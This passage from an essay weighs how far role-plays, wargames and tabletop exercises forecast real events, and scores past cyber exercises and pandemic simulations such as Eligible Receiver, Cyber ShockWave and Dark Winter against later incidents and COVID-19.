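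- Where did each main assumption in the scenario come from, and did any come from a company with a stake in the policy?
- Who chose the players, and which people with a different view did they leave out?
- Could the players have prevented the disaster? If so, how?
- Who decided the results of the players' moves, and did anyone overrule the rules or restart the game?
- Which findings describe what players did, and which describe what they said?
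- Which findings were already in the scenario?
- Can we see the scenario, the injects and the notes of the discussion?
- Who is responsible for fixing each problem, and by when?

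## What experiments show about role-play and scenarios as forecasts

A well-designed exercise can still be a poor forecast. Some experiments have compared people's actions in a role-played conflict with those of the real parties. Others have measured how imagining an event changes how likely people think it is.

### Acting out a real conflict

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) compared three ways of predicting what people in a conflict will decide. He chose six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. Forecasters read a description of a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list of three to six.

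One group of 290 people, mostly students, relied on their own judgement. A second group consisted of 21 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A third group of 933 people, also mostly students, acted out the conflict in the roles of the people involved, usually for an hour or less. The decision each role-play reached counted as its forecast.

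The role-plays matched the real decision 64 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the game theorists and 28 percent for the unaided participants. Guessing would have been right 27 percent of the time. In one case, based on an investment decision at British Steel, the board bought two new plants. Ten of the 17 groups playing the board also bought two, while most of the game theorists expected it to buy none.

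Some critics thought other kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had themselves tried to predict. He also dropped one of the original six, in which a drug company's board made a decision without the other side present. The combined results, in percent correct, were:

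| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| A steel company considers new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
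| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts that Green counted. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 tries. Green left out the drug company case, the only one where the game theorists did better, by 84 percent to 76. Leaving it out was sensible because the role-play had no opponent in it, but Green did so after the results were known.

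A single role-play was still wrong 38 percent of the time. The most common result across all the role-plays of a conflict was right in seven cases out of eight. Legislators usually play a game once, so they get the less reliable forecast.

### Thinking about the other side

At many tabletop exercises, participants discuss what an adversary such as China or a criminal gang would do and try to imagine its point of view, but nobody plays the adversary. Green and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong tested this approach in *Role Thinking* (2011). They asked 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 less experienced students to consider the point of view of each party in nine conflicts, and then to predict the decision. The naval students were right 31 percent of the time and the others 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for guessing. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60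 percent of the time.

The benefit therefore seems to come from the interaction. People find it hard to work out in their heads how one side's move will change the other's, and in a role-play they don't have to. When an after-action report includes a prediction of what an adversary would do, an official should find out whether anyone played the adversary or the participants only discussed what it might do. An AI agent played China in the July 2026 game for House members. Green's results can't show how well that works, because people played every part in his experiments.

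Asking experts for their opinion did little better than role thinking. Green reports in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* that experts' unaided forecasts of eight conflicts were little better than novices', and that more experience didn't help. A cheaper alternative to role-play may be to have forecasters list similar past conflicts and work from how those ended. Forecasts made this way were right 45 percent of the time in Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*.

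### How far to trust the role-play results

The evidence comes from very few researchers. Of the 158 role-plays in Green's first study, 119 came from earlier work by Armstrong and his colleagues, so the two bodies of work are not independent. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) defended the study against its reviewers and disclosed that he had told Green in advance that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to their concerns. Armstrong wanted somebody who believed in game theory to repeat the experiments, which would be the most convincing test. Replications of the full comparison by researchers unconnected with either man are hard to find.

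Critics also questioned what the study had compared. According to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of one of the replies, Gary Bolton argued that designing a role-play takes some knowledge of game theory. Green acknowledged that the game theorists showed no sign of having built formal models, so he may have tested their intuitions rather than game theory. That distinction matters much less to an official than to game theorists, because an official who asked a game theorist for advice would probably get the same intuitions.

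The list of possible decisions is a bigger problem for AI policy. In six of the eight conflicts, somebody compiled it after the conflict had ended, when they could include the real outcome. Nobody can do that for a crisis that hasn't happened. The football and nurses' disputes were the exceptions, and role-play did well on both, so hindsight can't explain the whole result. But all eight were ordinary disputes, with few parties and familiar choices. A crisis caused by advanced AI might depend on an option that no organiser had listed.

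Armstrong expected decision-makers to find role-play compelling because it shows them a vivid, detailed prediction. He counted that as an advantage, but people may find vivid detail convincing whether or not the prediction is accurate.

### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. The first group thought a Carter victory more likely than the second group did, although neither had learned anything new about the candidates. Carroll (1978) reported this in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, along with a similar result for a college football team's coming season.

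The effect depends on how easy the event is to imagine. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about a disease spreading on campus and had them imagine catching it. Students given symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches, then thought they were more likely to catch it, while those given vague symptoms, such as a malfunctioning nervous system, thought they were less likely to. An exercise about a blackout might therefore alarm legislators more than one about slowly corrupted financial records, even if the corrupted records were the greater danger.

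Extra detail can also make an event seem more likely, even though it can logically only make it less likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though the first question also covered a suspension that followed an invasion. Exercise scenarios contain many details like the invasion because players need a story.

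### A risk split into vivid parts

Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) explained a related effect in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a certain "support", the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind, and the judged probability of A as against B is

*support for A / (support for A + support for B)*

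People tend to judge an event more likely when its parts are named, because naming them reminds people of possibilities or makes them easier to picture. In one experiment, students estimated an average chance of 58 percent that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73 percent.

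The same thing could happen to an official at an exercise. At first, the official considers whether a major AI-enabled attack will hit American infrastructure next year. After a morning of scripted developments, the official considers whether such an attack will hit the power grid, the water supply, hospitals, ports or anything else. Both questions cover the same events, but in this invented example, naming the parts doubles the support.

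| How the question is put | Support for an attack | Support for no attack | Judged probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome split | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Attack split into parts | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Both outcomes split | 2 | 18 | 10% |

If a safeguard were worth buying only when the risk was above 15 percent, the official would reject it before the exercise and buy it afterwards, despite learning nothing about attackers. The 18 percent estimate could still be closer to the truth, for example if the official had forgotten about hospitals. The last row suggests spending equal time on how the year could pass without a major attack, for example because companies patch in time or criminals prefer many small thefts to one large one.

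In later experiments, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that splitting could lower estimates when the listed examples were unusual, which fits Sherman's finding about symptoms that are hard to imagine.

Even experts seem to overestimate probabilities after working through scenarios. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists considered scenarios for Canada's future, including Quebec's possible secession. They then gave probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes, and these added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the people he calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and had been the better forecasters in his main study, apparently because they were readier to take each story seriously. Officials can catch this mistake by listing every outcome, including "none of these", and checking that the probabilities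 add up to 100%.

### How both findings can be true

Green told his participants that the conflicts had really happened. They had to predict what Iraq and Syria did after Syria dammed the Euphrates, but not how likely Syria was to dam it. Role-play may therefore help predict what people will choose once they are in a situation, but it provides no evidence about whether the situation will arise.

An official can keep the two apart by multiplying them:

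*chance of the harm = chance of the situation × chance of the choice, given the situation*

Suppose that before the House members' game, a member thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China will have "Mythos-level" AI by 2027 and, if it does, a 20 percent chance that it will surround Taiwan that year. The chance of both is then 12 percent. If the member also thinks China would attack American railways in half of such cases, the chance of all three is 6 percent.

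Suppose that several good role-plays, with people playing the Chinese side, persuade the member that China would attack the railways in 80 percent of such cases. The member's estimate for the whole story should rise to about 10 percent. But if acting out the crisis also raises the member's estimate of the situation itself to 30 percent, the estimate for the whole story will rise to 24 percent. Most of that increase would come from the situation, which the organisers made up.

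### Wargames as research

Some political scientists think wargames can produce real evidence if researchers design them to do so. Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, argue that games are most useful for studying decisions that rarely happen or leave few public records, such as those in a nuclear crisis. Researchers can watch a group argue and reach a decision, rather than asking people in a survey what they would do. But games give researchers less control than ordinary experiments and usually have fewer participants, and it is always uncertain how well the players represent real leaders.

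Researchers can run the same game many times and change one condition to see how it affects players' choices. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a crisis game with 580 players. Some teams had a secret way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and some knew that their own system was vulnerable. The study found that fear of being hacked gave teams no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence in their own hacking was more dangerous, because it encouraged attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. Although the crisis was invented, comparing the teams provides evidence about choices that a single game for legislators can't.

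### What Intelligence Rising can show

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game in which teams playing governments and technology companies compete to build very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players have included staff of AI companies, think tanks and insurers.

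No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players already knew about the risks. Theft of AI models was among the most common events. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call their paper a set of reflections and say the game is mainly for teaching. They don't present these patterns as forecasts or give them probabilities. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, ruled on many of the moves on the spot, and wrote up what they saw. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They warn that they may have pushed the story in particular directions, and that players came mostly from groups already interested in AI.

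Their conclusions sometimes go further than that. They recommend that governments explore nationalising AI companies early, in case regulation isn't enough, and write that running the game has made them much more worried about an AI race leading to war. They may have learned something real about how rivals behave when one is about to win. But the game puts players in a race from the start, so it can't have taught them how likely a race is, and Carroll's experiment gives reason to worry that watching 43 imagined races has made one seem more likely to them.

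The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly so that players would consider that possibility. Real progress was then closer to the game's pace than to their own estimates. This is a reason to take fast progress seriously, but the evidence comes from actual AI development, not from the game.

The finding that nobody delayed is more useful, because it concerns a choice within a fixed situation. It may still reflect the rules, since each team had its own conditions for winning and no player faced a lawsuit or a worried board. Real companies sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did with some of its largest training runs in 2026, though with less at stake than in the last round of the game. The organisers could test how much the rules matter by running the game repeatedly with and without a penalty for unsafe deployment and counting how many teams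 wait.

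## The record of cyber exercises

American officials have rehearsed large cyberattacks since the 1990s, and some of those exercises are now old enough to compare with what attackers later did. The AI exercises held since 2024 are too recent for this, so the older cyber exercises are the better guide to how well an exercise's results match later events.

### How to score an exercise

This section compares each exercise with later events on five points: who attacked, how they did it, how much harm they caused, which weakness helped them or slowed the response, and when it happened. A good match scores 1, a partial match ½ and a miss 0. Anything the organisers left open gets no score.

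Judging how well a cyber exercise predicted later events requires counting its misses as well as its hits. An exercise may contain dozens of invented events, and one of them will probably resemble something that happens in the next twenty years, so a scorer who looks only for resemblances will conclude that every exercise was accurate. Vague findings such as "attackers will exploit human error" also deserve little credit, because they could hardly turn out false.

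The scores are still judgements, and another scorer would change some of them. Organisers rarely offer a scenario as a forecast, even if the audience takes it as one. If somebody fixes a weakness that an exercise exposed, the event in the scenario may never happen. Scale is especially hard to score. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, describes a "gaping hole" in the historical literature where estimates of economic losses should be.

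Five later events serve as the main comparison. The table follows the American government's account of who was responsible for the attacks.

| Event | Who | How | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power cuts, December 2015 | Russian military hackers | Stolen passwords, then remote control of circuit breakers | About 225,000 customers lost power, for up to six hours |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russian military hackers | A sabotaged update to Ukrainian accounting software | Destroyed data at companies worldwide; the White House put the damage at over $10 billion |
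| SolarWinds, discovered December 2020 | Russian foreign intelligence | A sabotaged update to network-management software | Spying on nine federal agencies and about 100 companies |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | A criminal gang | A leaked password, then software that locks files for ransom | The company shut a major fuel pipeline for five days, and some areas ran short |
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | Nobody; the company made a mistake | A faulty update to security software | 8.5 million computers crashed, disrupting airlines and hospitals |

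### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997 a team from the National Security Agency attacked the Defense Department's own computers in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. The team played hackers who worked for North Korea, Iran and Cuba and wanted to force the United States to change its policies towards those countries.

According to *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a declassified Department of Defense briefing, the organisers only simulated the first phase, in which hackers attacked power systems and emergency phone lines in cities from Norfolk to Oahu. The organisers based these attacks on weaknesses that specialists had assessed. In the second phase, the team used commonly available hacking tools to break into actual military systems, where it changed and removed data and interrupted email. SC Magazine, citing a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reports that the team got into the National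 Military Command Center on the first day, and that many systems had very simple passwords or none. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes a third phase of mock physical attacks, including a hijacking that role-players acted out on a real ship.

The real break-ins are close to conclusive evidence that attackers with ordinary tools could get into those systems, but the simulated blackouts show only that specialists thought such an attack was possible. Later accounts can blur this difference. For example, Martelle writes that the team "demonstrated the ability to compromise civilian infrastructure networks", although the briefing labels that phase as simulated.

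The defenders also struggled. The briefing lists poor detection, no process for coordinating the department's defence, great difficulty in identifying an attacker, and many open legal questions. A Marine general who observed the exercise noted how hard it was to tell a crime from a directed attack, and so to decide whether the police or the military should respond.

#### Solar Sunrise and Moonlight Maze

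Eight months later intruders got into at least 11 military systems through a well-known software flaw, in an incident that investigators called Solar Sunrise. According to the National Security Archive (2023), officials suspected Iraq because American troops were heading for the Gulf and the intruders had come through a provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of Iraq's few links to the internet. After three weeks investigators identified two 16-year-old boys in California and an older Israeli teenager who had been guiding them.

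The Defense Department concluded in its briefing that Solar Sunrise had "confirmed" the findings of the Eligible Receiver exercise. It did confirm the findings about detection, legal obstacles and the difficulty of identifying attackers, and the method of attack also matched. But the attackers in the exercise were hostile governments, while those in Solar Sunrise included boys, one of whom said they "did it for the power". The exercise may have made officials quicker to suspect a hostile state, though the troop movements and the link to the Emirates also gave them reason to, and the briefing still rated ordinary hackers as the most likely culprits.

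A more serious campaign, later named Moonlight Maze, had begun before the exercise. Westword reports that the campaign's earliest known break-in was at the Colorado School of Mines in 1996. The FBI's internal memo *MOONLIGHT MAZE* (1998) describes an intruder who reached an air force base in Ohio through a university and sent sensitive but unclassified files to Russia. When an FBI official first publicly confirmed the investigation, Chalmers reported that the intruders worked only during Moscow's business hours.

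These hackers wanted to steal files without anyone noticing. Organisers have a reason not to script such an attack, because the players would have nothing to respond to. Exercises therefore tend to feature loud attacks, and officials who learn from them may expect real attacks to be loud too. The SolarWinds intruders were also quiet and spent months inside federal networks before FireEye, a private security firm, discovered them.

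Eligible Receiver scores 1 for method and 1 for weak point. It scores ½ for attacker because a foreign government was behind Moonlight Maze, but it was not the government in the exercise and had a different aim. It scores 0 for scale because neither incident cut off any city's power. The exercise led the Pentagon to set up its first joint force for defending its networks in December 1998. That force was a forerunner of today's U.S. Cyber Command.

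### Digital Pearl Harbor, 2002

In July 2002 Gartner and the US Naval War College held a three-day exercise called Digital Pearl Harbor. Gartner sells technology research and advice, so it gains when clients worry about security, though less directly than a firm selling protection. About 100 people from industry and government took part, and 20 of them played terrorists, according to Harrington (2003), in *Experts*.

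Route Fifty's *War college calls a digital Pearl Harbor doable* (2002) makes clear that the organisers assumed from the start that attackers would have $200 million and five years, so these figures are not an estimate of what such an attack would take. The game could suggest that attackers with $200 million would succeed, but not that attackers with $2 million would fail, because no team had so small a budget. The smallest budget mentioned in The Register's *Mock cyberwar fails to end mock civilization* (2002) is $50 million and six months, for the team attacking the internet, which thought it could cause failures lasting a few days.

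The other teams' plans were more specific.

- **Telephones:** The team thought it could make the network collapse briefly, with perhaps 200 people. One member remarked that a bomb down a Manhattan manhole would be far cheaper.
- **Electricity:** The team thought it could black out a large city but not the whole country. It would attack transmission lines physically, use hijacked control systems to spread the failure, and then damage those systems to slow the recovery.
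- **Finance:** The team would slip small forged payments into the system that handles salaries and bills, perhaps over a holiday weekend. It expected the public to take 30 to 45 days to notice.

Craig Koerner of the Naval War College concluded that local attacks were possible but that lasting, nationwide harm was virtually impossible. Gartner's French Caldwell instead stressed that a "digital terrorist event" was possible, and IT World Canada's *Cyber-threat more than just a game* reports that he presented the results in Sydney to end scepticism about the threat. His colleague Richard Hunter said that the idea of America collapsing "with one keystroke" was "clearly false and intended to frighten children". Route Fifty ran *A digital Pearl Harbor might not be so easy* (2002) a month after its "doable" headline. These accounts all described the same three-day exercise, so a legislator who heard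 only one could have come away alarmed or reassured, depending on which it was.

The exercise was wrong about the attacker. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Capabilities for Cyberattack* (2007) found no published report of terrorists launching a coordinated cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and the later events in the table came from states, criminals and one company's mistake.

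The electricity team's method came closer to a real attack. In Ukraine, hackers took over the control systems of regional power companies and then disabled equipment that operators needed for the recovery, much as the team had proposed, but they did not physically attack the power lines. The finance team's plan also resembles a real attack. In February 2016, thieves sent forged payment orders from Bangladesh's central bank, timed around a weekend, and stole $81 million. However, they were after money and were not trying to undermine public confidence.

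The exercise's estimate of scale was partly right. The Ukrainian power cuts were regional and short, but none of the teams' reported plans resembled NotPetya, in which one sabotaged software update destroyed data around the world. The budget estimate looks worst in hindsight, because the gang whose attack stopped Colonial's pipeline got in with a single password.

### The Aurora generator test, 2007

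In March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, wrecked a 27-ton generator in a test for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). They disconnected it from the grid just long enough for it to fall out of step, then reconnected it, and the strain damaged the machine. MuckRock's *Aurora* reports that the test took almost a year to plan and three minutes to run. CNN obtained video of the generator shaking, smoking and stopping, and reported that the White House had been briefed.

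Unlike a tabletop exercise, the Aurora test broke a real machine. It is very strong evidence that switching circuit breakers at the wrong moment can destroy a large generator. The laboratory had no product to sell, but it had to justify its funding, and it later cited Aurora in a statement to the House Science Committee as an example of its contribution to national security.

The test is weaker evidence that hackers could get far enough to do this. CNN reported that the experiment involved hacking into a replica of a plant's control system. Control Global's *18 years later* maintains that the engineers did not break into the relays, the devices that operate the breakers, but used their existing settings. Power Magazine attributes misinformation about the event to how little the public has learned about it. DHS had a good reason to keep details from attackers, but the secrecy also left most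 viewers of the frightening film unable to judge how much hacking it showed.

The film drew attention sooner than it led to repairs. Vaas (2007) reported in *Congress* that by October 2007 a congressional panel wanted an investigation into whether power companies had made the recommended fixes. Three years later NERC (2010), the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, was still telling companies to report on their progress every six months until they had finished.

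Malicious code has since broken machinery, as when Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. But no publicly known attack appears to have destroyed a generator in the way the Idaho engineers did. The hackers in Ukraine opened breakers and left the generators alone, and staff restored power by hand within hours. The Office of Senator Risch (2016), who represents the laboratory's home state, argued that recovery could take much longer in the United States because many of its systems are fully automated. That may be right, but the Aurora test could not show it, since the test involved one generator and no recovery. Aurora scores ½ for method and ½ for weak point, and the test did not settle the other features.

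### Cyber ShockWave, 2010

On 16 February 2010 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, organised an exercise in which ten former officials played members of the government in an invented crisis while CNN filmed them. *Cyber ShockWave*, its report on the exercise, describes the scenario, which is set in July 2010. A malicious basketball app cuts off 20 million mobile phone users, and the number soon reaches 30 million. An attack on an electricity-trading system then combines with a heat wave, hurricane damage and explosions at two substations to cut power to more than 10 million customers.

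The centre thanks six organisations for support and guidance, including the antivirus company Symantec and SMobile Systems, which sold security software for phones. SMobile's chief technology officer was among the experts who helped develop the scenarios. According to TaoSecurity's *Reaction to Cyber Shockwave* (2010), Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, created the simulation with a group at the centre. Hayden was by then a principal at the Chertoff Group, a security consultancy whose founder, Michael Chertoff, played the national security adviser.

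The report suggests that the government consider requiring up-to-date virus protection on any device that connects to American networks. Such a rule could have brought Symantec and SMobile many customers. The rule may still have been sensible, but the exercise provided no evidence for it, because the designers had decided in advance that badly protected phones would cause the disaster.

The players in the Cyber ShockWave simulation argued over whether the president could legally seize phone networks or quarantine people's phones, a question lawyers could check against the statutes without believing any of the scenario. A reader who commented on Schneier's *Cyber Shockwave Test* (2010) therefore went too far in dismissing the event as "sensationalistic" and worthless, but had reason to complain about how the organisers used it. When panellists went to Capitol Hill to brief an audience, the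 Bipartisan Policy Center's *Cyber ShockWave panelists offer eye-opening analysis* described the simulation as having "demonstrated" the nation's vulnerabilities, although nobody had tested a network.

Nothing like the main plot happened in July 2010 or has happened since, but one minor detail of the script did resemble later incidents. The attackers bring down the electricity-trading system through the process that updates its virus definitions. Sabotaged updates later spread NotPetya and let in the SolarWinds intruders, and in 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software caused a worldwide outage without any attacker. The report's key findings include a call for more devices to have updated protection but do not mention making the updates themselves safer, so a legislator who read only the findings would have missed the most useful idea in the script.

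The exercise scores 1 for weak point because of this detail and because its phone users, like many NotPetya victims, had been slow to install an available fix. It scores ½ for method and ½ for the attacker, whom the players traced to a server in Russia but could not identify. It scores 0 for scale and date.

### Cyber Storm and GridEx

DHS has run a series of national exercises called Cyber Storm since February 2006. The first cost about $3.7 million and simulated a coalition of politically motivated hackers attacking energy and transport. It produced eight lessons, most of them about coordination. The government's computer emergency team could not keep up with the questions it received, and participants got several alerts about the same problem. They also had trouble working out whom to call where they had no existing contacts.

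DHS wrote afterwards that it was "moving rapidly" to turn these lessons into solutions. Congress asked for an audit, and more than two years after the exercise, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008) confirmed that DHS had completed 42 of its 66 listed follow-up activities, or 64 percent. Of the rest, DHS reported one as complete without enough evidence, 16 as under way with no completion date, and seven as planned.

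Many of the problems in Cyber Storm II, held in March 2008, resembled those of the first exercise. The completed work may still have been useful, since the second exercise was larger and brought in new participants, who may have been making the first group's mistakes for the first time. Many participants also said that the exercise had led them to update their contact lists and improve their response. But the count of 42 completed activities, some of them meetings, measures only effort, and GAO did not establish how much better the government would have handled a real attack.

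GAO's audit covers one exercise and its follow-up. Nobody appears to have published a systematic study comparing a large set of cyber exercises with the attacks that followed.

NERC has run a similar series for the power industry, called GridEx, every two years since 2011. Its reports have repeatedly recommended better information sharing and ways to communicate when normal networks are down. The third GridEx simulated cyber and physical attacks on the North American grid in November 2015, about five weeks before the Ukrainian power cuts. The timing was a coincidence, since every GridEx simulates an attack on the grid, and the hackers who caused the Ukrainian power cuts used no physical attacks.

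#### Why coordination problems keep appearing

Other exercises produced similar findings. The Congressional Research Service describes one called Livewire, which raised doubts about whether the government could detect the early stages of an attack without help from private technology companies. The SolarWinds case later justified those doubts. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) reports that three recent wargames about a deadly cyberattack again exposed dangerous confusion among policymakers.

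This agreement is weak evidence of poor coordination, because almost any exercise that puts several agencies into an ambiguous crisis will produce some confusion. If exercises produce reports of poor coordination 95 percent of the time when it is poor and 80 percent of the time when it is fairly good, the likelihood ratio of such a report is only about 1.2.

Real incidents provide better evidence than exercises. Investigators in Solar Sunrise met the legal obstacles that Eligible Receiver had revealed. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, a senior official told senators that the company had not contacted CISA, which heard about the attack from the FBI. However, E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* quotes Richard Andres of the National War College as saying the government had "gotten a lot better at assigning responsibility" since Eligible Receiver.

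### Whether vendors went with bigger disasters

The record does not support a simple rule that vendors inflate the harm. Cyber ShockWave, whose backers included security companies, featured an enormous invented disaster. But no vendor is known to have shaped Silent Horizon, a 2005 CIA exercise set five years in the future that involved a cyberattack as devastating as the September 11 attacks. No such attack came. Gartner, which had a commercial interest, helped run one of the more restrained exercises.

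These exercises are too few to show whether vendor backing leads to larger disaster scenarios. If only one of six had vendor backing, it would have the largest disaster by chance one time in six. Television could also explain ShockWave's scale, since a programme about a modest data theft would attract fewer viewers. The companies' influence is easier to suspect in ShockWave's choice of phones as the weak point and its recommendation about virus protection than in the number of people who lost power.

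### The scores

| Exercise | Attacker | Method | Scale | Weak point | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible Receiver, 1997 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Digital Pearl Harbor, 2002 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | – |
| Cyber Storm I and II, 2006 and 2008 | 0 | – | ½ | 1 | – |
| Aurora, 2007 | – | ½ | – | ½ | – |
| Cyber ShockWave, 2010 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GridEx III, 2015 | – | ½ | 0 | 1 | – |
| Total | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 1 |

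Cyber Storm gets ½ for scale because NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage hit several industries at once, as in the exercises, but did less lasting damage to essential services.

The exercises did much better at finding weaknesses than at predicting who would exploit them or how much harm would follow. Their score of 5 out of 6 for weak points is perhaps slightly too high, because three of the full marks rest largely on coordination problems, which exercises tend to find anyway. But even if those three scored only ½, the total of 3½ would still be higher than the scores for attacker and scale. Method scored in between, and Eligible Receiver, the only exercise with a full mark for it, was also the only one in which a team broke into working networks. Silent Horizon was the only scenario in the table with a clear date, and that date was wrong, but one case is little evidence about timing.

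## The record of pandemic simulations

Governments and research centres rehearsed pandemics many times before 2020, and all of those exercises can be compared with COVID-19. The five points used to score the cyber exercises apply here with two small changes. The cause of the disease replaces the attacker, and the way it spreads replaces the method. Scale, weak point and timing stay the same.

A new coronavirus caused COVID-19, and people still dispute its origin. It spread through the air, often from people without symptoms, and early on each infected person typically passed it to two or three others. The World Health Organization had counted more than 7 million deaths by March 2024, and the true number is much higher. Weak points in many countries included testing, protective equipment, hospital capacity and care homes.

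### Dark Winter, 2001

In June 2001 former senator Sam Nunn played the president in a two-day exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. A biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University designed the exercise with the research institute Analytic Services and with CSIS, the think tank that later ran the July 2026 game for House members.

*Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (Barrett 2006) sets out the exercise's assumptions, which the players did not know. Attackers infect 3,000 people in shopping malls in three cities. Each infected person infects ten more, 30 percent of the infected die, and the country has only 12 million doses of vaccine. The players chose to isolate patients and vaccinate the people around them, a method called ring vaccination. By the thirteenth day of the scenario, they had 16,000 reported cases and no vaccine left.

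#### The assumed rate of spread

The figure of ten matters so much because its effect compounds with each round of infection. The table shows how many people would catch the disease in each round after Dark Winter's 3,000 initial cases.

| People infected by each case | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

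The bottom row is close to the total that made the exercise famous, which Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* gives as up to three million infected and one million dead. If each case had caused two infections instead of ten, the third round of infections would have been 125 times smaller.

Historically, each smallpox patient infected about two other people. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. The first patients infected a median of two people each, and in more than two-thirds of the outbreaks the figure was three or lower. In *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001), published the same year as the exercise, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) assumed that each patient would infect three people.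 J. Michael Lane, who had run the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, told Scientific American that a patient rarely infected more than two or three people, and that patients usually felt too ill to leave their beds by the time they could pass the disease on.

The designers had some reason to choose a higher number. In outbreaks that spread mainly inside hospitals, the median was 12, and it reached 15 when staff did not recognise the first patient's disease, which could easily happen in an attack. Most people in the historical outbreaks had also been vaccinated in childhood, and many Americans today have not. The review *What was the primary mode of smallpox transmission?* says that nobody knows how fast the disease would spread in a developed country today.

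Ten is therefore a defensible pessimistic guess for the first round of infections. It is much harder to defend for every later round, because doctors would be looking for smallpox by then. Even in hospital outbreaks, the median was only three once staff had identified the first patient. Lane called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively.

The players in Dark Winter chose ring vaccination, the method health officials used in all 30 outbreaks that Bhatnagar and colleagues could study in detail. All 30 came under control. Those outbreaks started with a handful of patients rather than thousands in three cities, so ring vaccination might still have failed against a real attack. But it failed in Dark Winter because of the exercise's assumptions, so the result is not evidence against the method.

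An average can also hide how unevenly a disease spreads. Dark Winter's designers drew partly on a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia, in which one returning pilgrim is thought to have infected 11 people. Barrett notes that the pilgrim infected none of the 37 passengers on his bus and none of the 21 people in his household. Kosovo, which had few good clinics, had 5 percent of Yugoslavia's population but 71 percent of the cases. Nobody told the players about this pattern, which suggests that local health services affect the outcome a great deal.

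#### The smallpox vaccination plan

In December 2002 the Bush administration announced a voluntary plan to vaccinate about 10.5 million health and emergency workers in phases. Only about 40,000 civilians took part, or 0.4 percent of the planned number. The armed forces separately vaccinated several hundred thousand people. Reports of heart problems after vaccination discouraged many workers, who were also asked to risk side effects for protection against an attack that might never come.

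It is uncertain how much Dark Winter contributed to the plan. Scientific American reports that Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, referred to the exercise several times, and that the plan rested partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models. Barrett writes that participants won support for a vaccination campaign by briefing the vice-president and the national security adviser. His source is SourceWatch, an online encyclopaedia run by a campaign group, so the claim is weakly supported. The administration had other reasons to act, since somebody had mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in autumn 2001 and the country was preparing for war with Iraq.

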